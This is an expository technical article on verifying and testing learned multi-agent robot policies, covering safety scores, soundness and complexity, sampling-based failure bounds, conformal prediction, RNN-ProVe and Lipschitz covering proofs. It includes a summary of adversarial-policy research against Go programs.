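# Formal verification of learned multi-agent policies: what can be guaranteed when the safety condition is smooth

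## What is being verified, and what counts as a guarantee?

A learned multi-agent policy is the set of trained neural networks that control a team of agents, such as a drone swarm, a fleet of warehouse robots or several self-driving cars on the same road. Each network receives its agent's observations and any messages from other agents, and outputs that agent's next action. Engineers usually train the networks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their weights over many simulated attempts to increase a numerical reward, or by having them imitate an existing controller. Either way, nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the agents will always keep clear of each other.

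Researchers usually judge such a team by running it many times and counting the accidents. Formal verification seeks a stronger result, a proof that no state in a stated set leads to a violation. The techniques come from hardware and software engineering, where programs called model checkers explore every possible execution of a discrete model. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, contrast verification with falsification, the search for a single run that breaks the requirement. Finding such a run proves that the requirement can be violated, but finding none guarantees nothing, because the search may have missed a run that fails.

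### The joint state and the closed loop

An agent's state might consist of its position and velocity, which on a flat floor makes four numbers. The joint state x of a team of N agents lists the states of all the agents, so ten such agents have a joint state of forty numbers. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) uses a simple version of the physics, in which each agent's next state is a fixed linear function of its current state and its control input. The agent's network computes that control input from a slightly noisy measurement of the joint state. Substituting the networks' outputs into the equations of motion combines the policies and dynamics into a single rule, called the closed loop, that takes the joint state at one step to the joint state at the next.

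The joint state must include everything that influences the next step. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies a team of drones in which each drone sends one of 128 possible messages at every step to neighbours within a fixed range, so the state must include the current messages as well as positions and velocities. If a network has internal memory, the state must also include the contents of that memory.

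### Disc-shaped robots and a score for safety

A safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the joint state. The running example here is a team of disc-shaped robots in a plane, each of radius r, with the centre of robot i at p_i. Two discs overlap exactly when their centres are closer than 2r, which suggests the pair score

h_ij(x) = ||p_i − p_j|| − 2r,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The score is the width of the gap between the two robots. With r = 0.2 metres, centres one metre apart give a score of 0.6, and centres 0.41 metres apart give 0.01.

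This is a standard way to write the requirement. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), a framework for training safe teams, requires ||p_i(t) − p_j(t)|| > 2r for every pair at all times t ≥ 0. (This strict inequality counts touching as a collision, whereas h_ij ≥ 0 allows it. A designer can rule out touching by enlarging r slightly.) *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) states the condition for the whole team through the smallest distance between any two agents. In the notation used here, the team score h(x) is the smallest h_ij over all pairs (45 pairs for ten robots), and the team is safe when h(x) ≥ 0.

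A yes-or-no collision test gives less information than this score. Farooq and Iqbal place their drones on a 20-by-20 grid and define a collision as two drones in the same cell, so two drones in neighbouring cells and two in opposite corners both count as "no collision". The score distinguishes these cases, and its margin, the amount by which it exceeds zero, shrinks visibly before anything goes wrong. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, provides both a true-or-false result and a score. Manganaris and colleagues explain that each basic statement is true when some numerical function of the state reaches a threshold, and that a second value measures how strongly a run satisfies or violates the whole formula.

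Three grades of regularity matter for such scores.

- A function is continuous if it has no jumps, so that small enough changes in the input produce changes in the output as small as one likes. The height of a thrown ball is continuous in time; "collided", coded as 0 or 1, jumps.
- A function is Lipschitz continuous if its rate of change has a fixed ceiling: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·||x − y|| for all x and y. The number L is a Lipschitz constant. The distance a car has driven is Lipschitz in time, with L equal to the car's top speed.
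- A function is continuously differentiable if it has a slope at every point and the slope itself never jumps. The function x² qualifies, while |x| fails at zero, where the slope flips from −1 to 1.

The pair score does well on all three counts. If neither robot moves more than a distance d, the gap changes by at most 2d. The slope is well defined everywhere except where the two centres coincide. The score there is −2r, its lowest possible value, so the exception never affects a safe state. The team score is slightly worse because taking the minimum over pairs preserves the Lipschitz bound but introduces kinks wherever two pairs tie for closest.

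A smooth safety predicate is one whose score h is Lipschitz continuous and, where a method uses gradients, continuously differentiable. (Mathematicians often reserve "smooth" for functions with derivatives of every order, a stronger condition.) Only the score is smooth; the predicate is still either true or false and changes abruptly at h = 0. But because the score's rate of change is bounded, a proof can use it to extend a conclusion about one state to nearby states.

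### One decision or a whole trajectory

Researchers use the word "verified" for two different things, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification concerns a single output of the network. It checks whether any input in a given set produces an unsafe action. Their example is a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, and the property is that the network never selects "forward" for any sensor reading within a bounded error of the true one. This check doesn't require a model of the environment. Multi-step verification checks whether any trajectory of the closed loop that begins in a given set of starting states ever enters an unsafe state.

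A positive answer to the first question does not imply a positive answer to the second. Suppose two of the disc robots are driving straight at each other at 2 metres per second, each able to brake at 1 metre per second squared, and a verifier has proved that both networks command full braking whenever the gap is 1 metre or less. The proof is correct for every input it covers. But the robots close at 4 metres per second, and full braking reduces that by 2 metres per second each second, so they need a gap of 4 metres to stop. If they start braking only at 1 metre, they collide. To avoid this they must brake earlier, at gaps the property does not cover. Marzari and colleagues make the same point about robustness, noting that a policy that resists small disturbances at each step can still fail over a long run as errors compound.

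Teams are harder still to verify because a collision depends on what both agents do. When two robots meet in a corridor, swerving may be sensible for each if the other keeps straight on, but they collide if both swerve towards the same wall. Marzari and colleagues say a cooperative team violates a property if at least one agent's own policy can break it, so each agent can be checked separately. They leave open when these checks are enough to show that the team is safe.

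Step-wise methods are nonetheless more mature than multi-step ones. Only three entries in the survey's comparison table are multi-step, and two of them offer probabilistic guarantees. The survey also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, so runtime comparisons between tools mostly cover single decisions.

### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about the safety of a team come in four forms, and much confusion arises from reading one as another.

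| Kind of evidence | Form of the claim | What it quantifies over | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound guarantee | h(x) ≥ 0 at every step, from every starting state in the set | All states and disturbances that the model allows | The real dynamics and disturbances lie within the model |
| Proved probability | The model enters a collision with probability at most p | All runs of the model, weighted by their probability | The model's starting and transition probabilities are correct |
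| Statistical guarantee | The failure probability is at most p, with confidence 1 − δ | The distribution that produced the sampled runs | Independent runs, drawn from the distribution that the team will meet |
| Observed success rate | k of n runs succeeded | Those n runs | Nothing about the past runs; a good deal if used as a forecast |

Dong and colleagues give an example of a sound guarantee. For a pair of agents, they compute a set that contains every relative position from which the two networks would produce a collision one step later. If every position in that set already counts as a collision, then only agents in collision now can be in collision at the next step, and by induction a pair that starts apart never collides. The guarantee holds for any measurement error up to a fixed bound, but it assumes exactly known linear dynamics, networks built from piecewise linear units, and a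 joint state that stays within the region the computation considered. It does not cover disturbances that the equations leave out, such as a gust of wind.

A proved probability is also a mathematical result, but it describes a random process. Farooq and Iqbal build a Markov chain, a model in which the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one, and use the model checker PRISM to calculate a collision probability of 0.3%, against a threshold of 1%. That figure is an average over starting positions spread uniformly across the grid. It would be the same if a collision were certain from three in every thousand starts and impossible from the rest, so it cannot replace a guarantee that covers every start. The proof also covers only the calculation within the chain. Farooq and Iqbal estimated the behaviour of neighbouring drones from 1,000 separate runs, and they do not claim that their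 treatment of uncertain actions errs on the safe side.

A statistical guarantee needs no model of the policy. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) treat the policy as a black box that returns an action for each observation. They run it for a number of episodes under chosen levels of sensor and actuator noise, then use the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the true failure probability. The confidence level is chosen in advance. At 90% confidence, if the whole procedure were repeated many times, the limit would hold in at least 90% of the repetitions. The calculation requires episodes to be independent and identically distributed, so they reset the simulator and draw fresh noise for each one. The limit applies only to the kind of noise used in the runs.

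The last kind of evidence is the plain success rate. Zhang and colleagues report that teams trained with their method succeed in over 95% of cases in crowded two-dimensional environments, where an earlier version managed close to 20%. This is good evidence that the new method is better. A barrier function is a function of the state, and it is valid if the region where it is non-negative contains no unsafe state and a team following the policy never leaves that region. They also prove that a valid barrier function keeps a team of any size safe, but the theorem applies to a trained network only once someone has shown that the function it learned is valid. A success rate from only a few trials is weak evidence, even when every trial succeeds. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up training problems for robots, reports 95% intervals for its ten-trial experiments,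 and for ten successes out of ten the interval for the true success rate runs from 0.72 to 1.00.

The table's order does not always match how useful the guarantees are. A sound guarantee for a crude linear model may be less useful to an operator than a statistical guarantee from a detailed simulator running the actual networks. But only the sound guarantee completely rules out rare failures within its model.

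### Soundness, completeness and the cost of checking

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification algorithm as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) describes a complete algorithm as one that either proves the specification or extracts a counterexample. An incomplete algorithm encloses the network's behaviour in a larger, simpler set and checks that set. If the larger set is safe, so is the network. Otherwise, the network may or may not be safe, and the algorithm has to return "unknown".

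Dong and colleagues show how this happens with one moving agent that can steer around a stationary one on either side. A forward analysis computes the reachable set, all the states that the closed loop can enter, and encloses it in a convex shape, which has no dents or holes. A convex shape that contains both routes also contains the space between them, where the stationary agent sits. The analysis therefore fails to prove safety, although every simulated run is safe and the backward method described above succeeds on the same case. So an "unknown" result is not evidence of danger. Safety verification must be sound, but *No Soundness in the Real World* warns that the solvers behind some complete methods may use heuristics that break soundness.

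A complete verifier must settle every case, which can take a great deal of computation. *Fast and Complete* (2020) states the standard question as whether f(x) ≥ 0 for all x in a set C, where f is the network. Most verifiers assume networks made of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and a linear program answers the question quickly. But 300 units can have as many as 2^300, or about 10^90, on-off patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired earlier proofs that deciding whether any input produces a specified kind of output is NP-complete, and showed that the problem remains hard with a single layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the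 size of the network. The NP-completeness result applies to finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows to be coNP-hard for two-layer networks. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

The results above concern one pass through the network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks whose output becomes the next input, as in a closed loop. For ReLU networks only four units wide, it considers whether any starting point in a box reaches a target region. If the time limit is written as one mark per step, the question remains NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, so that thirty digits can represent a billion steps, the question is complete for NEXP, a provably harder class. With no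 time limit it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The proof builds networks that simulate arbitrary computer programs. Trained navigation policies are unlikely to resemble these, so the result does not show that any particular team is impossible to verify, but it does rule out a general procedure that decides safety for all time. The induction of Dong and colleagues avoids this obstacle by checking a single step, but it is incomplete because a team can be safe forever without passing that check.

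## What can testing and sampling show about a team of agents?

The complexity results above do not apply to testing, because it does not require working out what a network does on every possible input. Engineers can bound the failure probability from a record of runs, and the bound is simplest when every run succeeds.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so we can rule out every p for which that chance falls below 5%. The largest value left satisfies

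(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure probability after n runs without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. Ten thousand clean runs give a limit of about 0.03%, and lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes about three million clean runs. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

One failure among the n runs raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. If the engineers retrain the networks to remove that failure, they have a new policy and must start counting again.

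The limit applies to a whole run of the tested length. A warehouse whose robots make 1,000 trips a day could meet the 0.03% limit and still have a collision every three or four days. The risk grows with the length of the mission. A team with a one-in-a-million chance of colliding at each step, taking ten steps a second, has a 58% chance of a collision within a day. Marzari and colleagues list such failures, which are unlikely at any moment but likely over a long period, among the field's open problems.

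The derivation also depends on how the engineers choose the runs. Suppose the ten disc robots collide only when two of them enter a certain corridor from opposite ends, and one in 10,000 of the starting states used for testing leads to this. Ten thousand runs then have a 37% chance of missing the problem. If a new shelf layout later sends robots into the corridor in this way on one trip in ten, the failure rate becomes 10%. The limit calculated from the tests applies only to the old distribution of starting states. Tests without a collision also don't show what happens from the states between the sampled ones. That requires a bound on how fast the safety score can change from one state to another.

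Test runs are independent less often than one might expect. If engineers run each of 100 generated floor layouts 100 times, and the layout largely decides the outcome, they have closer to 100 independent tests than 10,000, so the limit is nearer 3% than 0.03%. The steps within a run are not independent tests either, because each state closely resembles the one before.

For teams, the most important assumption is that the other agents will behave as they did in testing. If a robot was tested only with copies of itself, then introducing another manufacturer's robot, a human driver or a software update to half the fleet changes the distribution of encounters, and the earlier runs no longer bound the failure rate.

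### Failures that an opponent can find

Random testing finds failures in proportion to how often they occur, so it can miss a rare weakness that an opponent could search for and then exploit every time. The clearest example is from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor. This self-play resembles a very large test programme in which the opponent is always a near-copy of the player.

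The attackers trained a network, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because imitating the victim would just have produced another good Go player. When it searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but could not read its weights. Training began against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

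The first adversary trained on 0.13% of KataGo's own computing budget and beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Its odd style of play led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes and repeated the attack. The second adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo failed to detect in time that the whole ring could be captured. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program did not look ahead, which by the 3/n rule puts its chance of not winning below about 0.3%. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games when the patched program examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than any human. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched program when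 that program examined ten million positions per move.

The attack did not require skill at Go, since amateurs easily beat the adversary. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several top programs, so exploiting the weakness does not require access to the network.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, each time training a new adversary against the defended program. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun to start a small share of the self-play games from ring positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which the victim trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary trained against the improved victim. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant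 points directly.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. After the nine rounds, the program usually beat every earlier adversary, and one new adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. However, resistance to known attacks did not reliably predict resistance to new ones. Most of the successful adversaries used further variants of the ring, which a human who has learned the idea can handle easily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but an attacker who can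 adapt keeps the advantage.

According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He won the deciding game by calm territorial play, so the match is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength and does not show whether ring attacks still beat the networks of 2026. It makes the earlier results look stranger, because an adversary that loses to amateurs had beaten KataGo without the handicap that the best human needed.

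Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter. Two population methods, league training and policy-space response oracles, produced policies that were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained exploiter still learned to beat the policies from every method in more than half its games. Some smaller games allow an exact check. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can identify an optimal move in any legal position. It distinguishes superhuman play, which means beating strong opponents, from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every position, and a high win rate can establish only superhuman play.

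Warehouse robots don't have an enemy trying to make them crash, so a worst-case opponent may be too pessimistic a model for them. In a cooperative task, it can even be useless. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a game in which two agents collect coins, and the plain adversary simply stopped collecting them. Every policy under test scored zero, so the test revealed nothing about any of them. A version of the attack that avoids such sabotage exposed a weakness that a test against copies of the same policy would never show. One policy worked only with partners that passed it clockwise. With a partner that had another habit, each agent waited for the other to move aside and neither made progress.

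*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party* (2025) trained agents that belong to neither side of a StarCraft II battle and found that their presence could degrade the performance of trained teams. Its claim that no existing defence can stop the attack still needs independent testing. Testers can also search for situations in which a policy fails, which can take less computation than training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for a varied collection of these situations without gradients or further training.

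All of these searches are forms of falsification, so finding a successful adversary establishes only a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is in the worst case.

### Conformal prediction and the scenario approach

Two sampling methods keep the safety score, which a pass-or-fail test discards, so they can compute a distance in metres from a set of runs.

Conformal prediction starts with n calibration runs and gives each a score s, with larger meaning worse. The scores of the calibration runs and of one new run must be exchangeable, which means that putting them in a different order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. (Independent runs from a single distribution satisfy this.) Choose an error rate α, and let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If k is at most n and q is the k-th smallest calibration score, then

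Pr(s_new ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

The scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore falls in the lowest k places with probability k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the probability. This proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution or how the policy works.

In the running example, each disc robot might predict where its neighbours will be over the next two seconds and plan around them. Let a run's score be the largest prediction error, in metres, for any robot, neighbour and moment in the run. With 999 calibration runs and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest score, say 0.3 metres. Suppose every robot follows its own plan exactly and always plans for a gap of at least 0.3 metres to each neighbour's predicted position. The real gap then stays at or above zero whenever the errors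 stay within 0.3 metres, which happens in at least 99% of new runs.

Scoring the run by its largest error is essential because each run contains many predictions. Ten robots that each track nine neighbours at 20 time steps make 1,800 predictions, and a guarantee that covered each one separately at 99% would allow an average of 18 errors per run.

The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs. An unlucky calibration set can leave the true rate lower, although with 999 runs it usually lies within about 0.3 percentage points of 99%. A larger problem, peculiar to teams, is that once all the robots keep an extra 0.3 metres, they move differently, so their neighbours react differently and the prediction errors change. The calibration runs came from the old closed loop, so the new runs are no longer exchangeable with them. Recalibrating changes the margin, which may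 change the errors again. One solution is to fix the margin and test the final closed loop with fresh runs, to which the 3/n limit applies directly.

The scenario approach deals with a designer who uses the samples to choose something. The designer picks d numbers, written θ, to minimise a convex cost (one shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips) subject to one convex constraint for each of N independent samples. Let θ* be the solution, and let V(θ*) be the probability that a new sample violates its constraint. If the problem always has exactly one solution, then

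Pr(V(θ*) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N − i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

With d = 1 the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the formula for a clean record. Suppose the single number is m, the largest clearance that all 10,000 runs maintained throughout. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.03% of new runs will have a clearance below m. This takes the same number of runs as a pass-or-fail test but gives a margin.

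The more numbers a designer has to choose, the more samples are needed. Finding the smallest disc that contains a neighbour's displacement over the next second means choosing three numbers, two for the disc's centre and one for its radius. With about 630 independent observations, the designer can be 95% confident that the neighbour will leave the disc at most 1% of the time. Choosing one number would take 299 observations, and choosing ten would take about 1,570. If a robot has nine neighbours, each with its own disc, the risks add up, and the chance that at least one neighbour leaves its disc could be as much as 9%.

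The convex version of the theorem does not apply to training the policy, which involves thousands of weights and is not a convex problem. It is suited to choosing a few settings around a frozen policy, such as a safety distance. Like conformal prediction, it bounds only how often violations occur under the distribution that produced the samples.

### RNN-ProVe and the memory of a policy

A recurrent neural network carries a memory from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what the agent saw earlier. This complicates sampling. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) address the problem with a method called RNN-ProVe in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement*.

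The memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. Writing it as z_t, to keep h for the safety score, the simplest recurrent network updates it by

z_t = σ(W_x·o_t + W_z·z_(t−1) + b),

where o_t is the current observation, W_x and W_z are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network then computes its action from z_t. RNN-ProVe fixes a situation, such as an obstacle directly ahead, and estimates the share of possible memories with which the agent would choose an undesired action there.

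Most combinations of hidden-state values never arise from any real history. A method that encloses the hidden states in a box includes many of these impossible combinations, so it reports failures that could not happen. Uniform sampling has the same defect. For an agent on a 4-by-4 grid, it gave a failure share of 23.87%, while a slow calculation restricted to feasible hidden states gave 1.44%.

Marzari and Marchesini record pairs of environment states and hidden states during training, and use them to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden state can occur in a given environment state. To verify a behaviour, they draw hidden states at random, discard those the classifier rejects, and run the policy on the rest. On the 4-by-4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of a million candidates, and the policy chose an undesired action for 1.42% of those accepted.

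Computing the exact volume of violating memories is impractical in general. Marzari and Marchesini prove that the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula. Their proof considers a single time step with a fixed observation, so the hidden state can be treated as the input to an ordinary network. Marzari and other co-authors had shown in 2023 that measuring the set of unsafe inputs to such a network is #P-hard. The result concerns exact measurement in the worst case and does not rule out estimates.

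RNN-ProVe reports its estimate with an error ε and a confidence 1 − δ, meaning that the estimated share lies within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent yes-or-no samples, the chance that the observed share differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

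With ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. Researchers can use the same formula when they sample random states to compare a decision tree with the network it copies.

That number covers only the sampling error. The total error in RNN-ProVe also includes the classifier's observed error rate and the uncertainty in that rate, which requires a second set of samples. In one worked example, a total error of 5% at 99.9% confidence takes roughly 10,400 samples in each set.

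Hoeffding's inequality is also inefficient for rare failures, because it doesn't use the fact that they are rare. A clean record of 459 runs puts the failure probability below 1% at 99% confidence, far fewer than the 26,500 runs Hoeffding's inequality requires. For an error of one in a million at the same confidence, the clean-record rule requires 4.6 million runs and Hoeffding's inequality about 2.6 trillion. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very low failure rates require very large samples.

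The published percentages make sense only as shares of the memories the classifier accepted, because the experiments divide the number of violating samples by the number of accepted samples. The formal definition instead divides the violating volume by the volume of the entire hidden space. The classifier learned only from histories that came up in training, and Marzari and Marchesini state that the certificates depend on how well training covered the feasible histories. The classifier may therefore exclude a memory that only an unfamiliar partner could produce.

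RNN-ProVe is a fast estimator and seems accurate where its estimates can be checked. On an 8-by-8 grid, it gave 13.37% in about 0.02 seconds, while the slow calculation gave 13.01% in more than 17 minutes. On a 16-by-16 grid, the slow calculation did not finish within its 45-minute limit.

The multi-agent experiments use the BoxPushing task, in which two agents must push a large box to a goal. The box moves only if both push at once, and each agent sees only the cell in front of it. The desired behaviour is for both agents to push when they stand in front of the box. The results are averages over ten independently trained policies.

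| Grid | Accepted memories, from a million candidates | Estimated violation | Error at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 41,061 | 1.18% | ±1.76% |
| 20 × 20 | 65,027 | 1.73% | ±2.12% |

In both rows the error is larger than the estimate. The first result is compatible with any violation share from zero to 2.94%, and the second with any from zero to 3.85%. The upper limits are useful, but the results do not show that the larger grid has more violations than the smaller one.

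### Can separate checks detect a joint collision?

RNN-ProVe uses the agent-by-agent definition from the previous section, in which a team violates a property if at least one agent does so on its own. For the numerical version, it measures each agent's violating share separately and reports the largest.

In the earlier example of two robots meeting head-on in a corridor, each robot can swerve toward the north wall or the south wall, and either swerve is acceptable in itself. Suppose each robot swerves north with half of its feasible memories and south with the other half, and the two robots' memories are independent. Neither robot ever chooses an undesired action, so the reported violation is 0%. Yet they swerve toward the same wall and collide in half of their encounters.

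More samples or a better classifier would not help, because the definition contains no term for the combination of actions. Separate conditions on each agent can describe only sets of the form "robot 1 takes an action from list A and robot 2 takes an action from list B". The safe outcomes in the corridor are north–south and south–north, but any pair of lists that allows both also allows north–north and south–south.

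A designer can repair this by making the individual conditions stricter. If every robot must swerve to its own right, one robot goes north and the other south, and checking each robot against that rule is enough to rule out the collision. However, the check also rejects teams that are safe because every robot swerves left. BoxPushing needs no repair, because the team succeeds exactly when both agents push, and this can be checked for each agent separately. The experiments therefore don't test the kind of case in which the definition fails.

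Even with suitable conditions, the chance that at least one agent in the team fails can be higher than the worst agent's failure rate. If each of two agents fails with 1.7% of its memories, at least one of them fails between 1.7% and 3.4% of the time, depending on how often they fail together. With ten such agents, the upper limit is 17%. The team's failure rate equals the worst agent's only if the worst agent also fails whenever any other agent does.

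A joint version of RNN-ProVe would have to sample combinations of memories that can occur together, since conventions the agents developed in their shared past may rule out some pairs. Hoeffding's sample size would not grow with the number of agents, because it does not depend on the number of dimensions. Finding enough feasible samples would be the obstacle. If 4% of random draws produce a feasible memory for one agent, only 0.16% of independent draws produce feasible memories for two agents at once, and almost none do for ten.

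Running the team avoids this problem because only feasible joint memories can arise in a run. An ordinary simulation that evaluates the team score would also have a 97% chance of exposing the corridor failure, through at least one collision, within five encounters.

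## Why does it matter that the safety score is smooth?

If there is a limit on how fast the safety score can change, a proof can cover the states between the tested ones. A finite number of checks can then settle whether a claim holds for infinitely many states.

### The covering argument

Let g be a numerical condition that should satisfy g(x) ≥ 0 at every state x in some region. It could be the safety score h itself or a condition on what the closed loop does next. Suppose that:

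- g has Lipschitz constant L on the region;
- g(x_i) ≥ m, for some positive margin m, at each of finitely many checked points x_i;
- every state in the region lies within a distance m/L of a checked point.

Then g(x) ≥ 0 throughout the region. To see why, take any state x and a checked point x_i within m/L of it. Moving from x_i to x can lower g by at most L times the distance, so

g(x) ≥ g(x_i) − L·||x − x_i|| ≥ m − L·(m/L) = 0.

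An ε-net is a set of points chosen so that every state is within distance ε of at least one of them. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) describes ε-net coverage as arguably the most popular one-shot way to turn samples into a deterministic guarantee.

The argument needs a known value of L. Suppose g equals 1 everywhere except at a single point, where it equals −1. A tester who can only evaluate g at chosen points will miss the bad point unless they happen to pick it. Choosing each new point based on earlier results doesn't help, because those results have all been 1, just as they would be if g were 1 everywhere. Whenever the tester stops, g could still be −1 at some unchecked point. So no finite set of checks can prove g ≥ 0 for an arbitrary function known only through its values.

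The same reasoning applies to a small disc of failures, which would matter more in practice than a failure at one isolated point. Continuity alone doesn't help either, since a continuous g can dip below zero and recover between two checked points, however close together they are. A Lipschitz constant limits how narrow such a dip can be. With L = 4, g can't fall from 0.2 to zero over a distance shorter than 0.05.

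### How many points a proof needs

Take L = 4, a margin of m = 0.2 and a square region measuring 10 by 10. Each checked point settles every state within 0.2/4 = 0.05 of it. If "distance" means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each point settles a square of side 0.1, so a grid with spacing 0.1 covers the region. That takes 100 points along each side, or 10,000 in all. (If L refers to straight-line distance, each point settles a disc, and the discs leave gaps at the corners of the squares. The spacing must then shrink to about 0.07, which roughly doubles the number of points.)

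A laptop can check 10,000 points in a moment, but each extra coordinate multiplies the number of points by 100. Two robots on a flat floor need four coordinates, two for relative position and two for relative velocity, if the policies and dynamics depend on nothing else. A third robot adds four more, which raises the number of points from 10^8 to 10^16. At a million checks per second, the proof for two robots takes under two minutes and the proof for three takes more than 300 years. Random testing doesn't need more runs when a robot is added. Ten thousand independent runs without a failure give the same 0.03% limit on the failure rate for three robots as for two, although that limit is only statistical.

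A region of width w in each of d coordinates needs (wL/2m)^d points, where L is the Lipschitz constant and m is the margin. Halving L or doubling m divides that number by 2^d, which is 16 for two robots and 256 for three, so reducing L or increasing m can save far more work than using a faster computer.

A uniform grid also uses more points than necessary, because a large score at one point proves that a large neighbourhood around it is safe. A verifier needs few checks where two robots are far apart, and can place most of its points where g is small. However, these neighbourhoods shrink to nothing as g approaches zero, so no finite number of them can cover a region in which g reaches zero.

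### Smoothness of the score, the closed loop and the certificate

Three functions may need to be smooth in a safety proof, and smoothness of one does not imply smoothness of the others. The closed loop is x⁺ = F(x), where x⁺ is the next joint state.

The first function is the safety score h. Its constant, L_h, usually follows from geometry, as it did for the disc robots. Knowing L_h guarantees that states near a comfortably safe state are safe now, but not that they stay safe.

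The second is the closed loop F. Its constant, L_F, limits how far apart two similar joint states can be one step later, and it depends on the networks as well as the physics. Suppose the next state changes by at most L_x per unit change in the current state and by at most L_u per unit change in the control input. If the team's joint policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, then

L_F ≤ L_x + L_u·L_π.

With L_x = 1 and L_u = 0.1, a policy constant of 1 gives L_F ≤ 1.1, and a policy constant of 20 gives L_F ≤ 3. A policy can also have no such constant. A network may give smoothly varying scores to "left" and "right", but if the robot takes the action with the higher score, its behaviour jumps where the two scores cross. Two starting positions a millimetre apart can lead to opposite swerves, even though the gap score h is smooth.

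The third function is the certificate, which a proof uses to extend a check of one step to all later steps. A barrier function B is one example. Suppose the designer wants to show that

g(x) = B(F(x)) − λB(x) ≥ 0

for some λ between 0 and 1. This ensures that B cannot become negative if it starts non-negative. If B has Lipschitz constant L_B, then g has a constant of at most L_B·L_F + λL_B. With L_B = 2, L_F = 1.1 and λ = 0.9, that comes to 2.2 + 1.8 = 4, the value in the grid example. The score's own constant does not appear here. The designer must separately show that h(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0.

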